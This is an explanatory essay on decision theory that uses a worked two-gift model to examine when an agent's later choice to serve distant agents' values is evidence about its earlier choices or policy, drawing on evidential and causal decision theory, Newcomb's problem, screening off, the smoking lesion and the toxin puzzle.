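# When a later choice to serve others' values is evidence about earlier decisions

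## What could it mean for a later choice to affect an earlier one?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Most of it concerns the effects of acts, as when a student revises for an exam because revising makes a pass more likely. But when two agents reason alike, one's choice can also be evidence of what the other will choose, even though neither choice affects the other. Decision theorists have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether an agent should consider such evidence when choosing. The same question arises for a single agent over time, because an agent and its later self usually reason alike. What the agent does later may therefore be evidence of what it does now, or of the rule it has followed all along.

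The puzzle is sharpest when an agent expects its later self to sacrifice something it values for agents with quite different values. That expectation may be evidence about the agent's present decisions, and through them about distant agents who decide in the same way. Or the agent may already know whatever it could have learned from the later choice.

### Two gifts

In a hypothetical case, an agent can make one gift on Monday and another on Friday. Each gift reduces the agent's payoff by 1, in units of whatever it cares about, and advances the values of a counterpart, a distant agent with different values whom the agent cannot causally affect. The counterpart makes one choice, and the agent gains 3 if that choice favours the agent's values and nothing otherwise. An agent that gives on both days ends up 1 ahead if the counterpart chooses favourably and 2 behind if it does not, while an agent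 that gives on neither day ends up with 3 or 0. Neither party observes what the other does.

It is Monday, and the agent is fairly sure that it will make Friday's gift. What does this imply for Monday's decision?

Friday's gift cannot cause Monday's, because by Friday the agent has already made Monday's decision. The agent's expectation that it will give on Friday can influence what it does on Monday. But the agent already has that expectation on Monday, and it would have the same influence even if Friday's gift never came.

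Friday's gift can still be evidence about Monday's decision, or about whatever in the agent produces both. A later event can be evidence of an earlier one, as a wet street in the morning is evidence of rain overnight. If the same stable trait produces the agent's choices on both days, someone who saw only Friday's gift would have reason to think the agent gave on Monday too.

A commitment could also connect the two days. If the agent promised on Sunday, or trained itself, to give whenever it can, then withholding on Monday breaks that commitment. But choices can be good evidence about each other without any commitment, as they are when an agent acts from habit. And if an agent regularly breaks its promises, those promises are poor evidence of what it will do. So whether choosing to serve others' values is enough to commit an agent at other times is a separate question from what that choice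 is evidence of.

### Acts as causes and acts as evidence

Decision theorists compare options by calculating their expected utility. For each option, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if the agent takes that option, then add up the products. They disagree about what "if" means in this calculation.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act using the ordinary conditional probability P(outcome | act), the probability the agent should assign to the outcome given that it does the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses a probability that reflects only what the act would bring about. Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew the distinction in 1978 and described the quantity EDT maximises as a kind of news value, meaning how welcome it would be to learn that one had done the act.

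An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a coin of unknown bias, shows how the two readings can differ. Heads on one toss is evidence that the next toss will land heads, but does not influence it. Suppose the coin is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of landing heads on each toss. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 50%. After one head, the probability of heads on the next toss is 82%. The order of the tosses makes no difference, so a person who saw only the second toss land heads should put 82% on the first having landed heads as well.

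Causal decision theorists hold that an agent deciding what to do should ignore what its choice indicates but doesn't cause, since a decision should aim to produce good outcomes, not signs of them. Evidential decision theorists reply that the agent should use the probabilities it would have if it acted. The two approaches rarely lead to different choices in everyday life, because most acts that indicate good outcomes do so by helping to cause them. They do lead to different choices when an agent deals with someone who thinks as it does.

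### Playing against a near-copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two isolated players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players know they are near-copies who think alike, a player who finds itself cooperating has good evidence that the other is cooperating too.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) uses a larger version adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who named this sort of cooperation "superrationality". Twenty participants receive the same letter. A participant who answers C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the others, and one who answers D adds $5 to their own. Each participant gets $5 if everyone answers D and $38 if everyone answers C. A participant who answers D while everyone else answers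 C gets $43.

If the other 19 are exact copies who decide deterministically in identical circumstances, the mixed outcomes cannot occur, and each participant in effect chooses between $38 and $5. Small differences, such as a lost childhood memory, more skill at basketball, or a letter in a different font, matter little because they don't affect the reasoning that leads to the answer. The more a difference affects that reasoning, the less evidence one participant's choice gives about the others' choices.

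With enough other players, EDT can favour cooperation even if they are only weakly similar to the agent. An agent's evidential influence on another is the probability that the other cooperates if the agent cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. This doesn't imply causation. Cooperating costs $5, and if the influence is d for each of the 19 others, it raises the amount the agent can expect from them by 19 × $2 × d. EDT therefore favours cooperation once d exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percentage points, which is far below the influence an agent would have on exact copies. With only one other player and the same payoffs, even a perfect copy would not be enough, since that player can contribute at most $2.

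The probabilities in this argument are degrees of belief. Oesterheld points out that two identical agents that always cooperate would show no statistical correlation, because neither agent's behavior ever varies. Their choices are still linked in the sense that someone uncertain about both should update their beliefs about one after learning the other.

Causal decision theorists accept this evidence but still defect. The players are isolated, so no player's choice changes the others' answers, and D pays $5 more whatever those answers are. Functional decision theory and some revised forms of CDT give the same recommendation as EDT here, according to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023). In functional decision theory, an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave one output or another. Choosing partly by what one's choice implies about things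 it does not cause is called acausal reasoning. The rest of the argument about Monday and Friday is mainly of interest to agents who accept some form of it.

Such agents still have to ask why they act as they do, because an act done for one reason is no guide to agents who aren't moved by that reason. Cooperating for superrational reasons gives a player no evidence about 19 opponents who reject superrationality. A player also can't exploit the link between his choice and the others' by making an exception for himself. Oesterheld imagines a participant called Dennis who settles on the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The others have no special interest in Dennis, but they may share his habit of making exceptions for themselves, so his rule is evidence that each of them is making one too. Likewise, in the case of the two gifts, if the agent gives on Friday because of something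 peculiar to Friday, the gift is weak evidence about its choice on Monday.

### Similarity and prediction

An act can also be evidence about what another agent has already done, if that agent predicted the act. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses, the expected value under EDT is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. Philosophers still disagree, and in the survey of them that Oesterheld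 cites, about 30% favoured two boxes and about 20% favoured one.

Philosophers often treat the twin prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem for each player, and the two do share a payoff structure. They differ in where the evidence comes from. A predictor examines the agent, or a model of it, at a particular moment and acts on what it finds. A near-copy works through its own problem without examining anyone, and reaches the same choice as the agent because the two reason alike.

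The difference between a forecaster and a merely similar counterpart matters once an agent chooses at two times. Someone who modelled the agent on Sunday could forecast both gifts and reward both, or only the second, so Friday's gift could bear directly on what the forecaster had already done. If the counterpart is merely similar, how each gift bears on its choice depends on which reasoning the two share. It might reason as the agent does on Monday, or as the agent does on Friday after a week of new experience, or it might share the general rule behind both of the agent's decisions. The counterpart in the two-gift case is merely similar, since it has no model of the agent and makes no forecast.

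### Screening off

Evidence can be real and still be redundant. The term for this comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose *The Direction of Time* appeared in 1956. A fact C screens off A from B when

P(B | A, C) = P(B | C),

so that for someone who knows C, learning A leaves the probability of B where it was.

Reichenbach's own example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) supposes that the restaurant serves tainted food on one night in ten. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, so the leading lady is ill 17% of the time overall. A stage manager who hears only that the leading man is ill should raise the leading lady's chance of being ill to about 43%, since his illness suggests bad food.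 A manager who already knows that the food was bad puts the leading lady's chance at 80%, and learning that the leading man is ill doesn't change that estimate.

The coin works in the same way. Once a person knows how the coin is weighted, no toss tells them anything about any other.

Partial knowledge of what two events have in common often fails to screen off one from the other. If the two actors also share a draughty dressing room, their illnesses remain somewhat connected even when we know about the food. When a common cause varies by degree, knowing the degree only roughly may not be enough either. Someone who knows that a coin favours heads, but not by how much, still learns something about the other tosses from each one.

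For the agent on Monday, A is Friday's gift, B is the counterpart's choice (or Monday's own decision), and C is whatever the agent already knows about itself. If the agent knows its own rule of conduct as exactly as the stage manager knows about the food, Friday's gift may add no further evidence about B. People disagree about how often an agent knows itself that well while it is still deciding.

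Direct knowledge of the others' choices can have the same effect. In another of Oesterheld's stories, a participant in the twenty-player game takes a postcard marked C to the post office. The postal worker, who now predicts these games almost perfectly, says that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The participant's own choice now provides almost no evidence about theirs, so EDT switches from favouring C to favouring D. The others have heard similar news and reason the same way, so most of them defect, and almost everyone ends up poorer than if the postal worker had said nothing.

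### Policies and updateless choice

Some decision theorists think the participant should post the C regardless of the postal worker's news. They argue from policies, which are rules that fix what an agent does in each situation it may meet. Before the trip to the post office, a participant comparing policies would have preferred "answer C whatever the postal worker says" to "answer C unless the news is bad". The similar participants would probably have settled on the same policy, and a forecast of mass defection could then no longer be self-fulfilling. Updateless choice means following the policy that looked best before one learnt certain facts, even after learning them. The standpoint before learning those facts is called *ex ante*.

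Updateless agents still respond to what they learn. An agent that bites into a foul apple throws it away, and it would have chosen that policy beforehand, so its choice is the same before and after the bite. The two choices differ in cases like the postcard, where merely being the sort of agent that reacts to a piece of news leaves the agent worse off overall.

In the two-gift case, the simplest policies are to give on both days, on neither, on Monday only, or on Friday only. An agent that picks a whole policy at once decides about both days together, so it doesn't need to infer Monday's gift from Friday's. It does need to if it decides one day at a time, and it may then also be unsure which policy its separate decisions form.

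### Cooperation with distant agents

The two-gift case is a small-scale example of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that an agent can have reason to help the values of distant agents because doing so is evidence that similar agents help its own. Oesterheld described the idea in 2017 as multiverse-wide superrationality. It starts from the claim that the universe is probably large enough to contain vast numbers of agents beyond any causal contact, some of whom reason about such matters as we do but want different things. Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering a bit further, for a gain of 1 by its own values, or do something worth 100 to distant agents who also care about art, science or friendship. Elsewhere, an agent devoted to art may face the reverse choice, in a world full of art and of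 misery that it could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, generosity in one is evidence of generosity in the other, and both end up better off. The evidence about any single agent may be weak, but if an agent's cooperation is evidence that each of a billion others is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million additional cooperators. The agents it helps need not be the ones who help it, as long as agents in similar positions act on the same reasoning. Treutlein adds that the possible gains depend on an agent's beliefs about the others, so an agent certain that they all share its values has nobody to trade with. An agent that takes ECL seriously will also have many chances to be generous over its life, and its counterparts may resemble it more closely on some of those occasions than on others.

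## When is a later choice evidence about an earlier choice or policy?

The strength of Friday's gift as evidence about Monday's depends on how strongly a lasting trait of the agent influences both choices, and on how much the agent already knows about that trait. A simple model of the two-gift case quantifies both factors.

### One type behind three choices

Suppose that each agent has one of two types, where a type is a lasting tendency in how the agent decides. A giving type makes each gift with probability 0.9, and a withholding type does so with probability 0.1. The agent doesn't know its own type and initially considers the two equally likely. Its counterpart has the same type, so the counterpart's choice favours the agent's values with probability 0.9 if both are giving and 0.1 if both are withholding. The type stands in here for the policy that the agent and the counterpart share.

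The type influences Monday's act, Friday's act and the counterpart's choice, so the three are correlated even though none of them affects another. Each gift has a 50% probability before the agent learns anything, so if the gifts were independent, the agent would make both 25% of the time. The agent actually makes both 41% of the time, because a giving type makes both 81% of the time and a withholding type 1% of the time.

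The type causes all three choices, just as the tainted food made both actors ill. Once we know the type, one choice is no further evidence about another. Among giving types, those who gave on Monday are no more likely than the others to give on Friday, and the same is true among withholding types.

The type screens off the correlation completely because the model contains no other source of similarity. In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett states the general rule that, in causal graphs, a *complete* specification of two variables' common causes screens off the correlation between them.

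### What Friday's gift is worth

Under EDT, Friday's gift is worth the agent's evidential influence on the counterpart multiplied by 3, the amount at stake in the counterpart's choice. The gift is worth making if that product is more than 1, the amount the agent gives up.

In the first case, the agent has forgotten what it did on Monday. If it gives on Friday, it should become 90% sure that it is a giving type, and the probability of a favourable choice is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it withholds, the probability is 0.18. The difference of 0.64 makes the gift worth 1.92. As with two tosses of the coin of unknown bias, giving on Friday also makes it 82% likely that the agent gave on Monday.

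An agent that remembers giving on Monday already knows what it did, but it can still learn from Friday's choice about its type, the policy behind its choices that the counterpart shares. Monday's gift made it only 90% sure of its type. A second gift would raise that to almost 99%, while withholding would bring it back down to 50%. The counterpart's favourable choice therefore has probability 0.89 if the agent gives on Friday and 0.50 if it withholds, so Friday's gift is worth 1.17.

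Friday's act could lower the agent's estimate of the chance of a favourable choice by more than it could raise it. Before the act, the estimate is 82%. Giving would raise it by 7 percentage points, and withholding would lower it by 32.

The case is symmetrical if the agent remembers that it *withheld* on Monday. Giving on Friday then raises the chance of a favourable choice from 11% to 50%, which is again worth 1.17. Having withheld on Monday therefore gives the agent no reason to withhold again on Friday.

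If the agent has a third opportunity to give, on Saturday, and remembers giving on both earlier days, Saturday's gift is worth only 0.24, much less than its cost.

| What the agent knows before it acts | Chance of a favourable choice if it gives | Chance if it withholds | Worth of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its earlier acts | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.92 |
| That it gave once | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
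| That it gave twice | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| That it is a giving type | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The gift is worth making whenever the agent's confidence that it is a giving type is between about 8% and 92%. A long record usually moves that confidence outside this range, but a mixed one may not. After one gift and one refusal, the agent's confidence returns to 50%, and the next gift is again worth 1.92.

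A long record of giving screens off nearly all the evidence from the next gift, but the little that remains can matter if there are many counterparts. If five counterparts share the agent's type and each can contribute 3, Saturday's gift is worth 1.18 and the agent should make it. After the first few gifts, each further gift the agent remembers reduces the value of the evidence from the next one by a factor of about nine. By the tenth gift, the evidence is worth about 0.00000006 per counterpart, so it would take about 18 million such counterparts to justify that gift. Writers on ECL contemplate far larger numbers. An agent that knows its type for certain has no reason of this kind to give, however many counterparts there are, because its type screens off the evidence completely.

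These figures also depend on how reliable the types are and how similar the agents are. If giving types gave 70% of the time and withholding types 30%, the first three gifts would be worth 0.48, 0.41 and 0.27. The first gift would be worth less because each act would reveal less about the agent's type. The agent would also take longer to learn its type, so the worth of later gifts would fall more slowly. If the counterpart had the agent's type with a probability of 75%, and otherwise the opposite type, every figure in the last column of the table would halve, and with a single counterpart every gift would bring the agent less than it gave up.

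The model treats each act as a chance result of the agent's type. It has no variable for the agent's own calculations, so if an agent withholds on Saturday because it has worked out that the gift is worth only 0.24, its refusal might be much weaker evidence about its type than the table implies. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent that reasons this way can already know its type.

### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole plan

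On Friday the agent can look back on what it did on Monday, but on Monday it has yet to make either choice. It could then judge its prospects by conditioning only on Monday's act or on both acts. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) defines a version of EDT for each approach.

Their agent alternates between acts and observations, and each observation carries some utility. A hidden state of the world, which the agent never sees directly, can influence both its acts and its observations. The agent's type plays this role in the two-gift case. To value a plan, the agent considers each observation that might come next, adds that observation's utility to the value of whatever follows it, and weights the sum by the observation's probability. If *h* is the history so far, *a* the next act, *e* the next observation and *u(e)* its utility,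 the action-evidential value of a plan is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

and its policy-evidential value is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, later acts) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)].

The sums run over every possible next observation, and "later acts" means everything the plan prescribes from then until the end of the agent's life. So the definitions differ only in what the agent treats as evidence about the next observation. Everitt and colleagues describe this as the contrast between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am".

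Both versions also require a plan to be time-consistent, meaning that at each later point the agent would still choose the act the plan prescribes. Without this requirement, a policy-evidential agent could apparently make rain less likely by planning to do something out of character whenever it rained. Conditioning on the plan would make histories with rain improbable because they would fit the plan badly. But if it did rain, the agent would usually prefer to do something more sensible, so the plan isn't time-consistent and the agent can't adopt it.

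CDT has no corresponding split. When a causal decision theorist supposes a later act, she supposes an intervention from outside, which is no evidence about anything that happens before it. Everitt and colleagues prove that conditioning on the next intervention alone gives the same probabilities for the next observation as conditioning on the whole series. A forum post, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, separates what an agent supposes, whether an act or a whole policy, from the rule by which it supposes it. In this setting, the choice between act and policy makes a difference only under EDT's rule.

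The action-evidential and policy-evidential agents choose differently in a problem about a parasite that makes people ill and fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of carrying it. Being ill has a value of -10, stroking a kitten has a value of 1, and for a fee of 4 a doctor will remove the parasite before it does any harm. An agent that skips the doctor will meet a kitten if it is healthy, and has a 20% chance of meeting one if it is infected. Infected agents stroke the kitten 80% of the time and healthy agents 20% of the time. Neither evidential agent would stroke the kitten, because doing so would be such bad news about the agent's own health.

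Action-evidential and policy-evidential agents disagree about whether to see the doctor. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it pays the fee. The policy-evidential agent values it at −3.5 and stays at home. Everitt and colleagues explain that, even before a kitten appears, the policy-evidential agent treats the fact that it *would* leave one alone as evidence that it is healthy.

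That result depends on the agent having to perform a second act even if no kitten appears. In their model, it performs the planned act with a probability of 50%. The histories without a kitten, in all of which the agent is infected, therefore fit the plan less well. If the agent had nothing to do in those histories, the same definition would put the value of skipping the doctor at about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would pay the fee too. This is because the definition conditions on the histories that fit the plan, and a history without a kitten would then automatically fit "don't stroke the kitten".

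The explanation in terms of what the agent would do works better if the planned act reflects a disposition, which the agent has whether or not a kitten turns up. Suppose 80% of healthy agents and 20% of infected agents are disposed not to stroke kittens. An agent that conditions on having this disposition should lower its estimated chance of being infected from 50% to 20%, and skipping the doctor is then worth −2. So a planned act in a situation that may never arise is evidence only if the agent treats its plan as a sign of what it is already like. The two-gift case avoids this difficulty because Friday comes whatever happens.

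Everitt and colleagues also analyse a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the closed box before deciding. The definitions give different values for the plan to look and then take only the closed box, but they lead to the same choice. For an action-evidential agent, looking is no evidence about the contents, so it expects to find the million half the time and values the plan at $500,000. A policy-evidential agent counts its later choice to take only the closed box as evidence about what it will see, so it values the plan at $990,000. Both agents take only the closed box without looking, because either would take both boxes once it had seen the contents.

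### The four plans on Monday

The agent in the two-gift case has four plans to compare. Conditioning on both acts in each plan gives the following values.

| Monday | Friday | Chance of a favourable choice | Cost of gifts | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give | Give | 0.89 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Give | Withhold | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Withhold | Give | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Withhold | Withhold | 0.11 | 0 | 0.33 |

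Giving on both days is best. The two plans with a single gift have the same value because an act is equally good evidence about the type on either day.

If an agent is already sure on Monday that it will give on Friday, that expectation is good news about its type, but it also means that Monday's gift adds less evidence. Monday's gift is worth 1.17 to this agent, the same as Friday's gift is worth to an agent that remembers giving on Monday. If the agent could be certain of two later gifts, Monday's gift would be worth 0.24, and the agent would do better to withhold it.

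Whether the action-evidential agent agrees with the table depends on when the benefit comes. If the benefit comes after Friday, the agent agrees, because both gifts are then part of the history the agent conditions on, and so the two definitions give every plan the same value.

If the benefit comes on Wednesday, an action-evidential agent counts only Monday's gift as evidence about the benefit. The agent values giving only on Monday at 1.46, giving on neither day at 0.54, giving on both days at 0.46, and giving only on Friday at −0.46. A policy-evidential agent still uses the values in the table. But if the agent sees on Wednesday what the counterpart has chosen, Friday's gift is no longer evidence about that choice, and under either definition the agent gives only on Monday.

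An agent that compares whole plans also avoids counting the same evidence twice. Considered alone, each gift is worth 1.92, so two gifts add up to 3.84, which is more than the maximum of 3 that the counterpart can contribute. Giving on both days instead of neither raises the chance of a favourable choice from 11% to 89%, which is worth 2.34, or 1.17 per gift.

### Why Monday's plan and Friday's choice agree

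A plan is of little use if the agent will later reject it. An agent that expects its preferences to change might even pay to restrict its later choices, and end up poorer than an agent whose preferences stayed the same.

In the two-gift case this doesn't happen. On Monday, giving on both days beats giving only on Monday by 0.17. On Friday, an agent that remembers Monday's gift finds that another gift is worth 1.17 and costs 1, so giving again beats withholding by 0.17. The margins match because both plans the agent compared on Monday included giving that day, so the comparison already accounted for what the agent learns by doing so.

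Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, draw on a general version of this result that Rothfus proved a year earlier. They use Richard Jeffrey's framework, in which an agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome learning that they are true. When the agent makes a choice, the new value of any plan is the old value of the plan and the choice together, minus the old value of the choice. A plan that includes the choice is equivalent to the plan and the choice together, so the same amount is subtracted from every plan still open to the agent, and their order can't change.

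On Monday, for example, the news that the agent will give that day has a value of 0.64, averaged over what it might do on Friday. Once it has given, the values of the two remaining plans fall from 0.67 and 0.50 to 0.03 and −0.14, so the gap is still 0.17. The result also holds for agents that act against their own plans. If the agent planned to give on Monday but withholds, giving on Friday is still better than withholding by the same margin.

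News from the outside world can be more disruptive. Huttegger and Rothfus describe someone with very low self-esteem who is considering a job at a prestigious law firm. She would accept in an imagined world where the firm wanted her and was otherwise just as she supposes. But if she actually received an offer, she would conclude that the job couldn't be so grand after all, and would turn it down. To make a plan she will stick to, she has to decide what to do if the offer *in fact* comes, taking into account what she would learn from it. Huttegger and Rothfus prove that if an agent evaluates its plans in this way, the best plan at the start remains the best throughout, even when news arrives.

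The proof fails if the agent counts "accept if they offer" as true whenever no offer comes. A plan then becomes a disjunction of the ways things might turn out if the agent followed it. One disjunction can be better news than another even though each of its parts is worse news than the matching part of the other. Everitt and colleagues' policy-evidential agent conditions on its plan similarly, which is why the histories without a kitten caused problems. In the two-gift case, the agent gets no new information between Monday and Friday, so it can read its plan either way.

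The agreement between plan and choice under EDT doesn't always hold under CDT. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a two-stage problem to show this. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses it. An agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the closed box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone. Before learning what the box contains, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was correct. Betting that it was correct wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

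When the time comes to bet, CDT recommends betting on the predictor, who is nearly always right. But each plan that includes that bet does worse than some plan with the opposite bet, whatever the prediction was. For example, taking one box and betting on the predictor pays $125 if the predictor foresaw one box and loses $75 if the predictor foresaw two. Taking both boxes and betting against the predictor pays $175 in the first case and loses $25 in the second. So a causal decision theorist who compares whole plans wants to bet against the predictor, while one who chooses a step at a time bets on the predictor, although all she has learnt in between is what she did. EDT recommends taking one box and betting on the predictor either way.

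Schwarz doesn't regard this as a serious defect in CDT. An agent at the first stage has no direct control over its bet at the second, and he thinks it should treat that bet as it would someone else's act. In his view, comparing whole plans wrongly assumes that the agent controls both acts. He adds in a later post, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, that having such control could even be harmful. If the agent can also toss a coin to decide between the boxes, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land, the best plan under CDT is to toss it and bet against the predictor, for an expected $75. An agent that decides one step at a time can take one box, bet on the predictor and expect $125.

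Philosophers have made similar charges against EDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) examines the charges against both theories and argues that, under the epistemic assumptions those charges rely on, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is open to similar ones. Rothfus's result limits the problem for an evidential agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way, because such an agent's ranking of plans can change only when it learns something from outside.

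The result depends on the agent's memory. Suppose each gift costs 1.5 instead of 1. Withholding on both days is then the best plan, worth 0.33, and giving on both days is the worst, worth −0.33. An agent that remembers withholding on Monday withholds again on Friday, because it values Friday's gift at only 1.17. But an agent that has forgotten Monday values Friday's gift at 1.92, so it gives, contrary to the plan it would have chosen at the start of the week.

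## Does knowing one's own policy screen off the later choice?

In the model of the two gifts, an agent that is certain of its type learns nothing from giving again. But an agent may not discover its type, or policy, before it has to choose. Philosophers developed much of the relevant argument by discussing a case about smoking, which critics of EDT use to argue that the theory gives bad advice.

### The smoking lesion

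In the version that Barnett takes from Ahmed, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a certain lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers are no more likely to get cancer than non-smokers, and the same holds among people without it. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she will get cancer.

CDT implies that she should smoke. EDT seems to imply that she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. That advice looks like a mistake, since abstaining can't remove a lesion she already has.

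Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that EDT, properly applied, tells her to smoke as well. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the idea that a sensation might reveal a hidden cause. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving. Say, for illustration, that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 90% of them and 10% of everyone else have the craving. Whether or not they have the lesion, 80% of people with the craving smoke, and 10% of people without it do.

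Someone who knows only whether a stranger smokes should put the chance that the stranger has the lesion at 52% for a smoker and 8% for a non-smoker. But Susan also knows whether she has the craving. If she does, her chance of having the lesion is already 69%, and smoking doesn't change it, because among people with the craving, smokers are no more likely to have the lesion than non-smokers. So even an evidential decision theorist can tell her to smoke.

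Susan still doesn't know whether she has the lesion. The craving screens off her act from the lesion because the lesion influences the act only through the craving. So an agent can screen off a common cause without knowing whether it is present, as long as she knows everything through which it affects her choice.

Not every cause produces a sensation, so Eells relied on something more general, a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. Huttegger (2023) sets out Eells's argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she already knows what she believes and wants, the act gives her no further evidence about the cause.

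Both assumptions can fail. A lesion might affect what an agent does without affecting what it wants, for instance by weakening its resolve at the last moment. Or it might change how much the agent values smoking, and the agent might act on its values without being aware of them. In either case, smoking could still be evidence of the lesion.

When the assumptions hold, though, the defence rules out some silly advice. Ahmed discusses a person who wakes up with no working clock and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work are usually late already, but many run because they know they are late, and she doesn't know whether she is. Once she takes account of her own reasons for running, her running is no evidence that she has overslept.

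### From cravings to gifts

The defence also applies to the two gifts if the agent's type affects its choices through a felt inclination. Suppose a giving type feels inclined to give on 90% of days and a withholding type on 10%, and both types usually, but not always, act on that inclination. On Monday the agent notices that it feels inclined to give. The chance that its counterpart chooses favourably is now 82% whether the agent gives or withholds, so Monday's gift costs 1 and provides no evidence about the counterpart's choice.

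The agent's feelings on Monday don't tell it how it will feel on Friday. Learning on Monday that it will give on Friday would therefore be further good news about its type, since the gift would probably mean that the inclination had returned. By Friday, however, the agent knows how it feels. A second inclination raises the chance of a favourable choice to 89%, the absence of one lowers it to 50%, and making the gift doesn't change the figure in either case. So Friday's gift can be evidence for the agent on Monday without giving it a reason to make the gift on Friday.

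The tickle defence works for an inclination that the agent can notice before it starts to reason. Superrational cooperation, however, depends on the agent and its counterpart reasoning alike. If the agent notices its inclination, runs through the tickle defence and decides to withhold cooperation, a counterpart that reasons in the same way may do so too. The agent can't tell from its feelings on Monday morning what it will decide after that reasoning.

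### What a policy is and when it exists

The "policy" behind the two gifts could be a mental disposition that the agent has on Monday and still has on Friday. It could also be an algorithm that both selves run, or an abstract list of responses that the agent uses to compare ways of acting. What the agent can know about its policy in advance depends on which of these it is.

Barnett has to say exactly what a policy is because, in his policy-based causal decision theory, an agent evaluates what its policy causes instead of what its act causes. He proposes that the policy is the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program, this is the original source code, even if someone first wrote it on a napkin. For a human, it is some collection of neurons. Because the policy must implement the procedure, it can't be traced back indefinitely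 to earlier causes. In a deterministic universe, the state of the world at the beginning of time already settles what the agent will do, but that state doesn't implement the agent's decision procedure, and nobody would want to say that the agent chooses it.

On this account, two agents can have identical procedures and still not share a policy. Barnett imagines a professor who writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students who each build an agent from it. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy of both agents, so each can count the other's behaviour as an effect of its own policy. In another version, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to produce the same design. Each agent then has its own policy, and neither policy affects the other agent.

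The counterpart in the two-gift case resembles the agent in the second version. Nothing suggests that the two come from a common blueprint, so Barnett's theory would give the agent no reason to favour the counterpart's values, however alike the two agents are. EDT still could give it a reason, because two agents that arrived at the same design independently may be good evidence about each other. The agent's earlier and later selves, by contrast, come from one source. Friday's gift can reveal the policy the agent was already following on Monday, unless the agent rewrote its procedure in between, in which case the gift mostly reveals the new one.

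It isn't always clear where a policy ends and its causes begin. If Susan's lesion were part of her policy, choosing a policy would include choosing whether to have the lesion, and Barnett's theory would imply that she should abstain. He prefers to treat the lesion as only an influence on her policy, but he admits that where to draw the line in general looks "worryingly arbitrary".

He also considers an agent that doesn't know whether it performed some earlier act, and argues that such an act must lie outside the policy the agent is now choosing. If he is right, an agent that has forgotten what it did on Monday can't choose both gifts together on Friday. But an agent can be uncertain about what it did because it is uncertain about its policy, and then its present choice may be evidence about both.

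If the policy is an algorithm, an agent could know every line of its code without having worked out what the code returns for the problem at hand. Finishing the calculation would then give the agent new information. Reichenbach's condition uses the agent's actual probabilities, and an agent that hasn't worked out what a fact implies doesn't yet have the probabilities that the fact would justify. So knowing the code screens off the later choice only for an agent that has also worked out what the code implies.

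An abstract list of responses raises a different difficulty, because a list becomes the agent's own only when the agent follows it. The agent can't know on Monday which list it follows without knowing what it will do on Friday.

### The decision as a common cause

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, treats the decision itself as the common cause. He had defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1976, but came to think that a causal decision theorist should take only one. He distinguishes an act from the decision that leads to it. By "decision" he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. The decision may come long before the act and may have other effects.

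He illustrates this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and the money depends only on what it finds, so by noon you have no reason to drink. If you make up your mind only at noon, you won't drink, and you won't have formed the intention in time. But if you decide tonight to drink, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and tomorrow's drink. The $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness, so you should decide to drink and, at noon, do it without reconsidering.

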